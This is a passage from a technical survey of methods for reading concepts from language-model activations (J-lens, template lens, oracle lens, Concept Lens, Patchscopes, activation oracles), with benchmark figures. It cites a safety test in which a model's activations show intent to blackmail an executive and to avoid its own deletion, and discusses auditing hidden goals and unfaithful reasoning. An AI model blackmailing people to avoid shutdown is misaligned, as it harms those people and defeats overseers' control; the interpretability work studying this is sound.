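The sum ignores the order of the pieces, so "houseboat" and "boathouse" get the same total. A more common problem is that a high score for one piece can make up for a missing one. An activation that scores 10 for "black" and 0 for "hole" gets the same total as one that scores 5 for each, so black coffee can match "black hole" as well as a black hole does. The simplified neuron for Michael Jordan avoids this with its threshold, which a sum of scores lacks. Taking the mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because it only divides every total by two.

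Gong and colleagues tested how well a word can be identified from its pieces. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five different models, split each in two (for instance, "airport" into "air" and "port"), and looked for the closest match among the J-lens directions of the 500 original words. The first piece alone matched the right word in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The mean of both pieces matched it in 23% to 67%, and in one model did worse than the first piece alone. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, so the pieces are informative, but a real vocabulary has far more than 500 candidates. A vector taken from the model's processing of the two pieces matched the right word at least 98% of the time.

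The main obstacle appears to be that the unembedding matrix has no row for the whole name, since a model can produce a multi-token word in one step if it has a row for it. Kaplan and colleagues added rows and input vectors for multi-token words to Llama-2-7B, deriving them from the assembled activations. They briefly trained the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic text, the model then predicted the new whole-word tokens correctly 40.2% of the time. With the original vocabulary, it had predicted the first piece of these words 41.3% of the time, an easier task because many words share a first piece. The change worked less well on English Wikipedia text, where the corresponding figures were 17.1% and 32.2%, mostly because the model often predicted the old first piece instead.

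### The gradient of a phrase

The J-lens gets its direction for "black" by measuring how a small change in the activation affects the score of "black". The obvious extension would do the same for "black hole". The probability of saying the phrase next is the probability of "black" times the probability of "hole" once "black" is there, so

log P(black hole) = log P(black) + log P(hole | black).

The gradient, which collects the effects of small changes in each number of h, is also a sum of two terms. The first favours every phrase that begins with "black", and only the second distinguishes "black hole" from "black coffee". Ordinary text doesn't provide the second term, because that term depends on what the model would predict after outputting "black", and the prompts used to fit the lens nearly always continue with something else.

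"Black" would rarely come up if the model were left to generate text on its own. Forcing "black" into the prompts makes the gradient well defined for a given phrase and place, but many of the resulting texts would be nonsense, and the model's response to nonsense may reveal little about how it normally uses the concept. Inserting the word would also take a lot of compute. The thousand prompts behind Anthropic's J-lens have 128,000 positions, and each phrase would need its own insertion at every position included in the average, whereas for single tokens one matrix per layer serves the whole vocabulary.

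### What one activation holds about later tokens

A phrase gradient is useful only if the activation contributes to the second term. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured something close to this contribution in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In one illustration, the paper transplants the activation at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into an unrelated prompt, supplies the first token of the answer, "New", and checks whether the model continues with "York". The best version used a prompt of ten vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens.

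On 1,000 test positions, the trained prompt predicted the second token correctly in just over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a table of word pairs, which guesses from the first token alone. The activation therefore contains considerable information about the second token beyond what can be inferred from the first. The 48% figure is probably somewhat high for ordinary text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the first token correctly. Accuracy for the second token was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the first was highest in the last layer, so a readout near the output works best for the first token of a name and less well for the rest.

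The information is harder to extract with a linear map, which is what a lens applies before its final normalization. The trained prompt beat the best of the other methods, which included linear maps, by 24.8 percentage points on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the linear maps received only the activation and not the first token. But the result fits the view that the later layers help turn a concept into a sequence of tokens, and that one matrix can't fully replace them.

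For multi-token named entities, accuracy was 44% for the second token, 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth, about the same as for other text or slightly lower. These results show that a middle-layer activation often contains information about several upcoming tokens, whether or not they form a name, but they don't show that the model stores an upcoming name as a unit.

### J-lens results by length of name

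*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests how the length of a name affects the J-lens. It uses 126 questions, each with an unspoken intermediate concept whose name is one to four tokens long, and measures how often the concept appears among the J-lens's top ten entries. The J-lens does well on one-token names and gets sharply worse as names grow longer. Averaging its scores over all the tokens in a name does not help, possibly because the later tokens score poorly. A model is unlikely to output the ending of "photosynthesis" before it has output "phot", so including the ending in the average would mostly dilute the one useful score.

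For comparison, Anthropic's researchers built a lens with a separate direction for each complete word, and it performed about equally well at all name lengths. The models therefore probably don't represent concepts with long names less clearly. The size of the J-lens's decline at each length is uncertain because the test had only 126 questions across four lengths, but the contrast between the two lenses on the same questions is hard to explain unless the J-lens causes the decline.

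In a test of 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with multi-token names, J-lens swaps also changed the answer much less often when the names were long. For a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, replacing a whole-name direction for Tchaikovsky with one for Beethoven changes the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first tokens of the names, "tch" and "beeth", can't produce this change. Anthropic's researchers suspect that multi-token names also explain some of the failed swaps in their other experiments.

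### Whether the first piece is enough

In practice, a fragment may be enough to identify the concept. Someone who sees "black" in the readout of a passage about gravity and light will think of a black hole. Gong and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They found that the first tokens of concepts with two to four tokens remain readable in the J-lens. When they gave a model the correct first token together with the original prompt, it completed the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases.

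The 89.9% depends heavily on the prompt. A model that has just read about an object with gravity strong enough to trap light can continue "black" with "hole" even if it gets nothing else from the activation, so the figure doesn't show how much of the concept the fragment itself conveys. The method also requires the right fragment to be known in advance. In the black hole example, "black" was eighth on the list, and any of the seven entries above it might have been the start of a phrase. When Gong and colleagues chose first tokens from the J-lens ranking instead of the answer key, the right concept was among the resulting candidates for only 30% to 56% of 2,400 prompts, depending on the model.

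Fragments also differ in how much they reveal. "Black" is at least a word, but Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and few readers would guess the word from "n". The tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i", but its first token for lower-case "hawaii" is "ha".

The first piece of a word is most useful for confirming a concept the reader already suspects. In the blackmail example, a safety test in which the model reads emails that give it leverage over an executive, the J-lens shows "black" and "ext". A reader who suspects blackmail or extortion will recognize both. An automatic search for "blackmail" would miss them, and so might a person scanning thousands of readouts without knowing what to expect.

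## Lenses extended to whole words and phrases

The unembedding matrix has no row for "black hole", so three methods take directions for longer names from the model's activations. The template lens averages the activations that occur just before the model would output a name. The oracle lens uses a network trained to predict such activations from the text of a phrase, and Concept Lens uses activations from just after the model has processed the name. All three need a source of candidate names. For the template lens and Concept Lens, finding the right candidates has been harder than scoring them.

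### The template lens

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the template lens. To get a direction for "photosynthesis", Anthropic's researchers had Claude write short passages that never use the word but stop just where it would come next. The passages vary in topic and style, so they have little in common except that next word. The researchers ran the model on each passage and averaged the activations at the last position. They did this for about 12,700 common words, using a few hundred forward passes per word.

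Let μ_w be the average for word w, μ the average over the passages for all words, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The direction for w at a given layer is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

Subtracting μ removes what all the passages share. Whitening, which multiplies by the inverse covariance, reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The score of w is the inner product of t_w with the activation.

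Whitening can make a large difference. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Before "photosynthesis", the first number is on average 2 higher than usual and the second is 1 higher. Without whitening, the direction is (2, 1), and the score rises by 5 before "photosynthesis" but fluctuates by about 20 from text to text. Whitening divides by the variances, 100 and 1, which gives (0.02, 1). The score now rises by 1.04 and fluctuates by about 1.02, so the signal is about four times as strong relative to the noise.

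With these directions, the lens can show whole words for concepts that the J-lens shows only in fragments. In the blackmail scenario, it shows "blackmail" instead of "black" and "ext". On a question with photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, it ranks the whole word first, while the J-lens shows at best "phot". The whole-name directions in the Tchaikovsky swap were also templates. The reverse swap changes the model's answer for Beethoven's nationality from German to Russian.

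The template lens performed about equally well on names of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got sharply worse as names got longer. On one-token names, the two lenses performed similarly. In the test with names of different lengths, the template lens was slightly worse than the J-lens at reading one-token concepts and modestly better at swapping them. On another 50 one-token concepts, it was better at reading and worse at swapping.

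*Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026), a small independent replication on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, found the same pattern with 12 words and 144 new passages.

| Tokens in the name | Template lens: right word ranked first of 12 | J-lens: first token in top ten of 248,320 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the trend down each column is informative. The test is also easier than reading an intermediate concept, because in every passage the model was about to output the word. The replication's swaps, which used a cruder method that adds the difference between two averages, worked less well than Anthropic's. One swap changed the model's answer for the birthplace of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russia to Germany. The reverse swap brought Tchaikovsky into the text but did not change the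 answer.

### Templates and the J-lens

The template formula contains no slopes, yet under idealized conditions it gives the same direction as an average slope would. Let g(h) be the probability that w comes next when the activation is h. A J-lens direction for w would be roughly the average gradient of g. Stein's lemma, a general form of the integration by parts that links the J-lens to regression, states that for Gaussian activations

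average of ∇g(h) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(h)(h − μ).

The average on the right weights each activation by the chance that w follows it, so it equals P(w)(μ_w − μ), where P(w) is how often w occurs overall. The average gradient is therefore a constant times Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ), which is the template without λI. The argument also holds when w is several tokens long. The template thus avoids the main difficulty with computing the gradient of a phrase, which is having to force the phrase's first tokens into the text.

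Several of the assumptions are false. Real activations aren't Gaussian. The J-lens takes its slopes at the final residual stream, not at the output probabilities, and it includes effects on later tokens. The most serious problem, as with the regression result, is probably that the next word also depends on other positions. For example, passages that lead up to "photosynthesis" tend to be about biology, so the template will contain some of the model's representation of biology even if strengthening that representation wouldn't make the model more likely to say "photosynthesis".

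The replication compared the two kinds of direction for one-token words and found a median cosine similarity of 0.115. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated directions in a space of this size typically score about 0.014, so the two kinds are related but far from equal. This is a harsh test of the argument, though, because ec75hash estimated the covariance of 5,120 numbers from just 624 passages, and a poor estimate of Σ would lower the similarity even if every assumption held.

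The template lens has some of the faults expected of a correlational method. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer in early layers where an intermediate step should be. A small set of words also ranks near the top for many texts unrelated to them, and Anthropic's researchers deleted those words from the list.

The template lens does poorly even at the last layer, where reading should be easiest. The J-lens at that layer reproduces the model's own prediction. When the next word was on the template lens's list, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time. Applying the model's final normalization first helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

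### Lists fixed in advance

The template lens can only return names from a list written in advance, and even a long list misses most of what a model might represent. Gong and colleagues measured this on 2,400 fill-in sentences, each with an unstated intermediate concept of two to four tokens. A list of 12,800 concepts, about the size of Anthropic's, contained the right concept for 10.8% of the sentences. Tripling the list to 38,400 raised this to 25.7%. When the longer list contained the right concept, the lens ranked it in the top ten for 77% to 91% of sentences, depending on the model. The list's coverage therefore limited the lens much more than the quality of its directions did.

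*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release for Qwen3.6-27B, includes a template lens with 13,731 entries, such as "New Zealand", "ice cream" and "what this means". *thinkies v3* has nearly 1.6 million phrases of one to eight words for a single layer of the same model. Its documentation warns that the reliability score used to filter phrases measures only whether different templates give the same direction. A phrase can therefore have a very stable direction that doesn't match the meaning of its label.

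A longer list also contains more near-synonyms, which are hard to tell apart. When ec75hash expanded the 12-word list to 175 words, many of them about deception, the right word came first for only 31% of new passages and reached the top ten for 52%. The lens identified the right group of words, such as deception or honesty, 65% of the time. Some templates were also ambiguous, so "bluff" responded to a cliff. Thirteen templates were weak because the model rarely predicted the intended word at the end of the passages written for that word.

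A fixed list has advantages. The lens scores every text against the same entries, so a researcher can track one concept, such as blackmail, across thousands of transcripts and compare the scores. Reading activations this way is also fast. And because the list doesn't depend on the prompt, a high score for "blackmail" can't come from a program that read the prompt and guessed the concept.

### The oracle lens

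The oracle lens works without the list. Anthropic's researchers built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 from two extra models. The reconstructor takes the text of a phrase and outputs a direction for it, and the oracle takes an activation and writes a few phrases.

1. Train the reconstructor on phrases from Claude's own responses, with template directions as targets. It can then estimate a direction for a phrase that has no template.
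2. Use it to build a large dictionary of phrase directions, and express sample activations as sums of a few of them.
3. Train the oracle to write the phrases in those sums when it receives the activations.
4. Freeze the reconstructor and improve the oracle by reinforcement learning. The oracle writes K phrases p₁, …, p_K, the reconstructor turns each into a direction r(p), and the reward is higher the better a sum a₁r(p₁) + … + a_K r(p_K), with no negative weights, matches the activation.

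Reinforcement learning is useful in the last step because the phrases are discrete text, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass the matching error through them.

The finished oracle lens explains 31% of the variance of whitened activations on average. Whitening makes every direction count equally, so a few coordinates with very high variance can't dominate the figure. A random direction would explain about one part in several thousand, so the phrases capture a substantial part of the activation. The other 69% may be content that can't be put into words, or that the oracle failed to find a phrase for.

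The oracle lens's phrases can convey more than a list of words. At an unremarkable token in an email's sign-off in the blackmail scenario, the lens returns "blackmail him by revealing", along with phrases about making the executive's affair public and having a hold over him. For a program that changes a dictionary while looping over it, the lens returns "delete keys while iterating" and the resulting error message. Before Claude begins replying to a prompt about a dose of acetaminophen, the lens returns a phrase stating that the dose is toxic.

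The oracle lens returns plausible continuations of the text at most tokens, but often returns comments on the situation at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages. For example, it returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system will be wiped. When the researchers let the model continue from that timestamp, it wrote only the expected next text, "2 hours ago". Nothing in the training rewards commentary at some positions and predictions at others, so the difference probably comes from the activations.

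The reward depends only on whether a phrase's direction fits the activation, not on whether the phrase is true. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than natural language autoencoders do, because its reconstructor is frozen and can't adapt to what the oracle writes. They haven't shown this by experiment.

The Hugging Face account agu18dec has published several versions for Qwen3.6-27B. *Oracle Lens* reports that one of them explains 18.3% of whitened variance with eight phrases. A direct search through the phrase dictionary explains 48.3%, so the dictionary contained better phrases that the oracle didn't find. More supervised training did little to close the gap. The oracle explained 15.7% with 10,000 labelled activations, 18.3% with 100,000 and 17.9% with 200,000. In a later version, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, 600 steps of reinforcement learning raised the variance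 explained from 12.0% to 15.5%.

*oracle-lens-data* describes a way to train a reconstructor without first building templates. Each training example pairs a passage of 1 to 32 tokens that the model wrote with the activation just before the model started writing it. The examples come from about 2.5 million generated texts. If the reconstructor learns the average activation for each phrase, it does much the same job for phrases as averaging over many passages does for a single word.

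### An oracle lens on buggy code

Striking phrases are easy to select after the fact, so it helps to test the method where the right answer is known. *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) does this with an oracle lens for Qwen3.6-27B. The model reads a short program with a bug, without being asked anything, and the lens then reads one activation at the end of the file ten times. For nearly all the bugs, the model didn't mention the problem when continuing the file, but it predicted the faulty output when asked and could explain the problem.

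One program subtracts orders from stock without stopping at zero and prints −2. The code has no minus sign before a number, but nine of the ten readouts gave a negative result, and one of the examples shown is −2. For a corrected version of the program, the readouts gave positive numbers. Across 24 correct programs, the false-alarm rate was 0.5%. Random vectors of the same length produced mostly multilingual nonsense.

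The lens got the type of outcome right more often than the details. For example, one program treats a refund as a negative quantity and prints −53.52. Six of ten readouts gave a negative total, but with amounts such as −5 and −34. Another gave a positive total of $52. Someone who trusted the exact wording would be misled.

Most of the other bugs did not appear in the readouts. The lens never showed that a battery charge came out at 104%, or that a program charged shipping to exactly the customers who should have had it free. It found almost nothing in languages other than Python, and no readout indicated why a program went wrong.

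Without a question about the output, the model may never have computed 104, or may have computed it at a different position or layer, so these failures do not prove that the lens missed content that was there. The evaluation treats them as proof because the model could predict the wrong output when asked, but the question itself can prompt the model to compute it.

### Concept Lens

Concept Lens, the method in Gong and colleagues' paper, has the model under study generate candidate names for each prompt, then builds a direction for each candidate and compares that direction with the activation. This avoids both the fixed list and the compute-heavy training.

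The first stage, Propose, takes clues from the top 100 tokens in a J-lens or R-lens ranking of the activation. In the event-horizon example, one clue is "black". The model then receives a new prompt containing the original sentence, a statement that a model reading it will think of a concept, and the clue as the concept's first token. It completes the name in the most likely ways, with at most four tokens in total. From "black" it might propose "black hole" and "black body". After removing duplicates, the method keeps up to 25 candidates per layer.

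The second stage, called Score, needs a direction for each candidate C. The model reads a fixed text, the carrier prompt, which tells it to remember C and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Only C changes from one carrier prompt to the next. The activations in the sentence about Paris therefore contain a component that is the same for every candidate and a component that reflects C. Subtracting the average μ_t at each position t removes the shared component, and a weighted average over positions gives the direction:

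v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t).

Σ_t is a sum over positions. Gong and colleagues set the weights α_t using 300 single-token words, giving more weight to positions where the result agrees with the word's J-lens direction.

The carrier activations come from one layer, but the activation to be read may come from another. Score therefore looks for a direction v at the layer being read that has the same average effect on the output. If J_c and J_s are the lens matrices at the carrier layer and the layer being read, v minimizes

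|J_s v − J_c v_C|² + λ|v|².

The penalty λ|v|² keeps v from growing very large to match effects that the layer barely has. Finally, the method ranks candidates by the cosine between norm(J_s v) and norm(J_s h), where h is the activation. A cosine ignores length, which is appropriate because the length of v_C has no clear meaning. The method scores ordinary vocabulary tokens the same way, so "black hole" is ranked against "black" and every other token.

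This carrier prompt produced the vectors that matched the right word at least 98% of the time in the test with split words such as "airport". In a similar check with the R-lens on three models, the right word was among the top ten of the whole vocabulary at least 99.6% of the time. The carrier prompt therefore preserves which word the model has read. But these are common words with their own tokens, so the results don't show that the directions are equally good for rarer names.

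### Results on five models

Gong and colleagues tested the full method on the 2,400 fill-in sentences. They counted a sentence as a success if the right concept reached the top ten at any layer in a wide middle range, which was 26 layers in the smallest model and 52 in Qwen3.6-27B. The table also gives the results when they added the right concept to the candidates.

| Model | Full method, J-lens | Full method, R-lens | Right concept supplied, J-lens | Right concept supplied, R-lens |
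| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 80.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 83.3% | 81.8% |

On average, the full method succeeded on 36.6% of sentences with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for a template lens with 38,400 entries. Random rankings succeeded on less than 0.1%, so the generous rule about layers doesn't explain the results.

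Most of Concept Lens's advantage over the template lens comes from better candidates. When the right concept was supplied, the template lens reached 67.5% to 80.8%, and on the two largest models it was within three percentage points of Concept Lens with the J-lens. The comparison is also harder for the template lens, which has to rank the right concept above tens of thousands of other phrases, while Concept Lens has at most a few dozen candidates per layer besides the vocabulary.

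Swapping Concept Lens directions can also change a model's answers. Gong and colleagues paired sentences that test the same property of two different concepts. While the model processed one sentence, they removed its concept's direction and added the partner's, at a strength measured on the partner's sentence. They counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out. With J-lens directions, swaps were clean in 38% to 59% of trials on four of the models and 15.7% on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with under 2% for random directions.

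Their template lens reached only 1.4% to 9.8%, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's successful template swaps. One possible reason is that whitening favours directions along which activations vary little, so a strength measured along one of them may be too small to have much effect.

### Cost and vocabulary

Gong and colleagues also compared the resources the three methods need on Qwen3.6-27B. GPU-hours are for Nvidia's A100 chip and exclude fitting the J-lens itself.

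| | Template lens | Concept Lens | Oracle lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names it can return | 38,400 on a fixed list | Any of up to four tokens that the model proposes | Free phrases |
| Preparation | 20–30 GPU-hours and $1,500–2,000 for passages | 0.05–0.1 GPU-hours | 2,000–4,000 GPU-hours (estimate) |
| Layers covered | 52 | 52 | 1 |
| Storage | 43 GiB | 5 GiB | 169 GiB |
| Time per prompt | 0.56 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 5.1 seconds |

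Concept Lens needs very little compute to set up, but it takes about eight times as long per prompt as the template lens because it builds new directions each time. For a few hundred prompts on a new model, it clearly needs the least compute overall. For monitoring millions of texts for a known set of concepts, the template lens would soon save more compute than its preparation used. The compute the oracle lens needs is hard to justify unless the phrases have to be long or unforeseen.

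No good evidence yet shows which of the two open-vocabulary methods is more accurate. Gong and colleagues compared them at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the layer that had a public oracle lens. The oracle lens had the right concept among its ten outputs for 2.2% of sentences, compared with 1.1% for the J-lens version of Concept Lens and 2.8% for the R-lens version. But the first tokens of the concepts become easy to read only around layers 50 to 60 of that model, so layer 44 was too early for all three.

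### Whether the proposer is guessing

The oracle lens sees only the activation. Concept Lens also sees the prompt, so its proposer could guess "black hole" from the description alone.

Gong and colleagues removed the clue to test how well the model could guess concepts from the sentence alone. The table shows how often the right concept was among its candidates.

| Model | J-lens clues | R-lens clues | No clue |
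| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 63.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 60.8% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% | 75.5% | 70.6% |

R-lens clues helped on four of the five models. J-lens clues helped on only one, and the other four models found the right concept more often with no clue. Much of the method's success at finding candidates therefore comes from the prompt.

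To test whether the score might still depend on the activation, Gong and colleagues took the candidates that the model had proposed without being given a clue and kept the sentences where these included the right concept. They compared Score with a ranking that uses no readout, only how likely the model was to write each candidate after the prompt. Score put the right concept in the top ten for 85% to 98% of these sentences, and likelihood did so for 71% to 88%. On Llama-3.3-70B, Score led by only 90.0% to 88.1%, and on Qwen3-14B likelihood put the right concept first more often, by 32.7% to 20.1%. Score also had the advantage of using its best result from any layer in the range. So on the larger models, ranking candidates by likelihood does nearly as well as the readout.

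A better control holds the candidates and their directions fixed and changes only the activation. For pairs of sentences whose candidate lists both contained the right concept, Gong and colleagues pooled the lists and scored them against one sentence's activation, then against its partner's. The concept was among the top ten candidates 61% to 88% of the time with the right activation, but only 1% to 11% of the time with the partner's. When the choice was just between the two concepts, the one belonging to the activation's own sentence scored higher in 93% to 99% of cases. The score therefore depends on the activation, and a guess from the prompt can't account for the result.

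However, only 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs qualified for the control, depending on the model, and these are presumably the easier ones. The researchers also chose one layer per model where the signal looked clear.

A more basic limitation is that the two sentences in a pair describe different things. An activation from the sentence about gravity and light will contain information about physics, which favours "black hole" over an unrelated concept even if the model never combined the clues. The control therefore shows that the activation contains information related to the concept, but not necessarily the concept itself.

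Pairs of concepts that begin with the same token partly address the first-token problem, because the first token can't distinguish them. Score got both members right in 19 to 26 of the 37 pairs, depending on the model, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Averaging the lens directions of all the pieces got 18 pairs right on Llama-3.1-8B, close to Score's 22, but only 7 on each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, where Score got 26 and 19. The directions contain information beyond the first token. But the sentences used for each pair also differ in what they describe, so the problem of related information remains.

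A stricter test would use sentences that share nearly all their words but imply different concepts. Gong and colleagues come close in one example, where they put the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one. This is a single hand-picked case, though, and the surrounding conversation still differs.

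### Whether the model used the expected concept

All the scores on the fill-in sentences depend on the model representing the concept in the answer key as an intermediate step. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. A model could learn to connect "boundary", "gravity" and "light" directly with "event horizon", without representing a black hole. The benchmark would then count a lens that correctly omitted "black hole" as wrong, and would count a false readout of "black hole" as a success.

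Their results on rephrased sentences suggest that this happens. They turned 1,518 of the fill-in sentences into questions and instructions that kept the description, the property and the answer. On Gemma-3-12B, Concept Lens with the J-lens still found the right concept for 43% to 56% of them. On Qwen3-14B, it did so for 0.3% to 4.2%, compared with 31.5% of the full set in its original form. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. The readout could also have failed for another reason, such as the concept appearing at a different position. ec75hash had this problem with the template lens, which found nothing at the last few positions before an answer but found unnamed concepts such as vertigo at the words that hinted at them.

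The swap experiment includes a more direct test of whether the model used the concept. When Gong and colleagues removed the concept's direction without adding another, the original answer dropped out of the top ten in 57% to 70% of trials with the J-lens. Adding a random direction had this effect in only 3% to 10%. This suggests the models often relied on something along the concept's direction. But the control added a direction instead of removing one, so it doesn't show how often the answer would drop out after removing any direction strongly present in the activation. Removing the direction of a related concept, such as "neutron star" for the black-hole sentence, would be a fairer comparison. If the answer stayed in the top ten after that but dropped out when "black hole" was removed, that would be much stronger evidence that the model used the concept in the answer key.

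## Readouts that describe an activation in sentences

A verbalizer can write "event horizon" one token at a time, so it doesn't need a direction for the whole name. Its many layers can also perform nonlinear computations that a lens's single matrix can't. It can express relations through word order too, whereas a ranked list of tokens could be identical for "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

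These abilities also make verbalizers harder to trust. A model that can write fluently about broccoli or basketball can use learned associations to produce a plausible description even when the activation contains something else, or nothing relevant. This is called confabulation, and much of the research on verbalizers is about measuring or reducing it.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use an existing model as the reader, with no training:

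1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the activation h at one layer and position.
2. Write a target prompt that asks about a placeholder, such as "The color of x is green or purple?"
3. Run the model on the target prompt, but overwrite the vector at x with h at a chosen layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

The model has no access to the source prompt in the second run, so the answer can only come from h, from the target prompt or from the model's general knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues used the same technique to insert an activation into a word-repetition prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) treats even the logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases of Patchscopes.

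Reported accuracies can be inflated because researchers usually insert h into each layer in turn and count the readout as correct if any output contains the right answer. In Li and colleagues' tests on athletes' sports, Patchscopes was right 73% of the time by this rule, but 22% with one fixed pair of layers.

### The purple broccoli

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Concept Lens, tested how often general knowledge overrides the activation in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. They took the activations at "broccoli" from short source prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and inserted them into the question about green or purple. They asked each question with the colours in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. To choose the colours, they counted how often each colour appeared with each noun in a public dataset built to imitate the Llama models'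 training data. The statement always gave the second most common colour for the noun, and the question offered the most common one as the alternative.

When a model strongly associated a noun with its usual colour, the readout named the stated colour in 23% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Faithfulness was 18.84% lower on average than for nouns without such an association, and 11.84% to 28.47% lower for individual models. In a similar test with "he" and "she", Llama 3 8B never gave the less expected answer.

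The team's correction, BALOR, asks the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of x. This measures what the model expects without the context, and BALOR then subtracts that expectation from each token's score:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with the activation − α · score without it.

Suppose "green" scores 5 and "purple" scores 4 with the activation, while "green" scores 6 and "purple" scores 2 without it. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are 4 for "green" and 6 for "purple", so the answer changes to purple. With the more stable version of BALOR, the readout named the stated colour in 49% to 73% of cases.

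This suggests that many of the missing colours were in the activations. But the right answer in this test is always the less expected one, so any procedure that pushes the model away from its expectations could raise the score, even if the activation contained no colour. Adding cases where the broccoli is green would show whether the correction recovers the stated colour or just avoids the usual one.

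### LatentQA and activation oracles

LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Anthropic extended the approach in December 2025 with activation oracles, which should answer any question a researcher asks. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model, the model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains one placeholder per activation, and the method adds each activation to the vector at its placeholder in an early layer. The question follows in ordinary words. Training uses three kinds of examples:

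- questions about the target model's behaviour when it has a particular instruction, such as to act like a pirate (these come from LatentQA)
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it expresses a positive sentiment
- predicting the text just before or just after the activation's position, which requires no labels.

One test used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Anthropic's researchers gave an activation oracle the model's activation at the marker where the assistant's turn begins and asked for the secret word. Activation oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, including this one, although they had never trained on activations from the fine-tuned models.

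Anthropic's researchers also warned that oracles may be too expressive. A target model might represent several clues that a user is Irish without combining them. An oracle that reads those clues could draw the conclusion itself and present it as the target model's belief. The question put to the oracle can prompt such guesses. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

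### Text inversion and withheld activations

An oracle learns to predict nearby text, so it can answer many questions by reconstructing the prompt and reasoning from it. Researchers call this text inversion. A correct answer obtained this way shows that the activation encodes the prompt, but gives little evidence of how the target model has processed it.

A simple check is to give the reader model the original text instead of the activations. Li and colleagues did this with six kinds of relational fact, such as the currency of the United States. They used the same model as target and reader. The table shows average accuracy.

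| Model | LatentQA-trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A reader that answers "dollar" may therefore have recovered only "United States" from the activation and supplied the rest itself. To test whether recovering the text is enough to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct texts from activations. They gave only the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64%. The trained reader may have worked differently, but these scores don't show whether it took its answers from the activation or supplied them itself. In another experiment, the reader contained facts that the target lacked, and it often answered from those facts.

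A stricter version withholds both the activations and the text to measure how much the reader can answer from the question alone. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) recommends this as a standard check. The paper tested public oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where nearby text doesn't contain the answer, and they scored at or near chance on all three.

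- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- A user's preference changed the model's answer, and the model's written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning without such influence.
- The model worked on a puzzle that lacked a key piece of information, and the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing it. When the oracle read identical phrases from solutions to complete and incomplete problems, it classified them the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

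In another case study, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own training. On some of these topics, it gave more information without activations than with them, perhaps because the fine-tuning had weakened the censorship. The oracles did better on tasks close to their training, such as predicting neighbouring tokens and detecting a slight artificial change to the activations before it affected the model's text.

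### Better oracles

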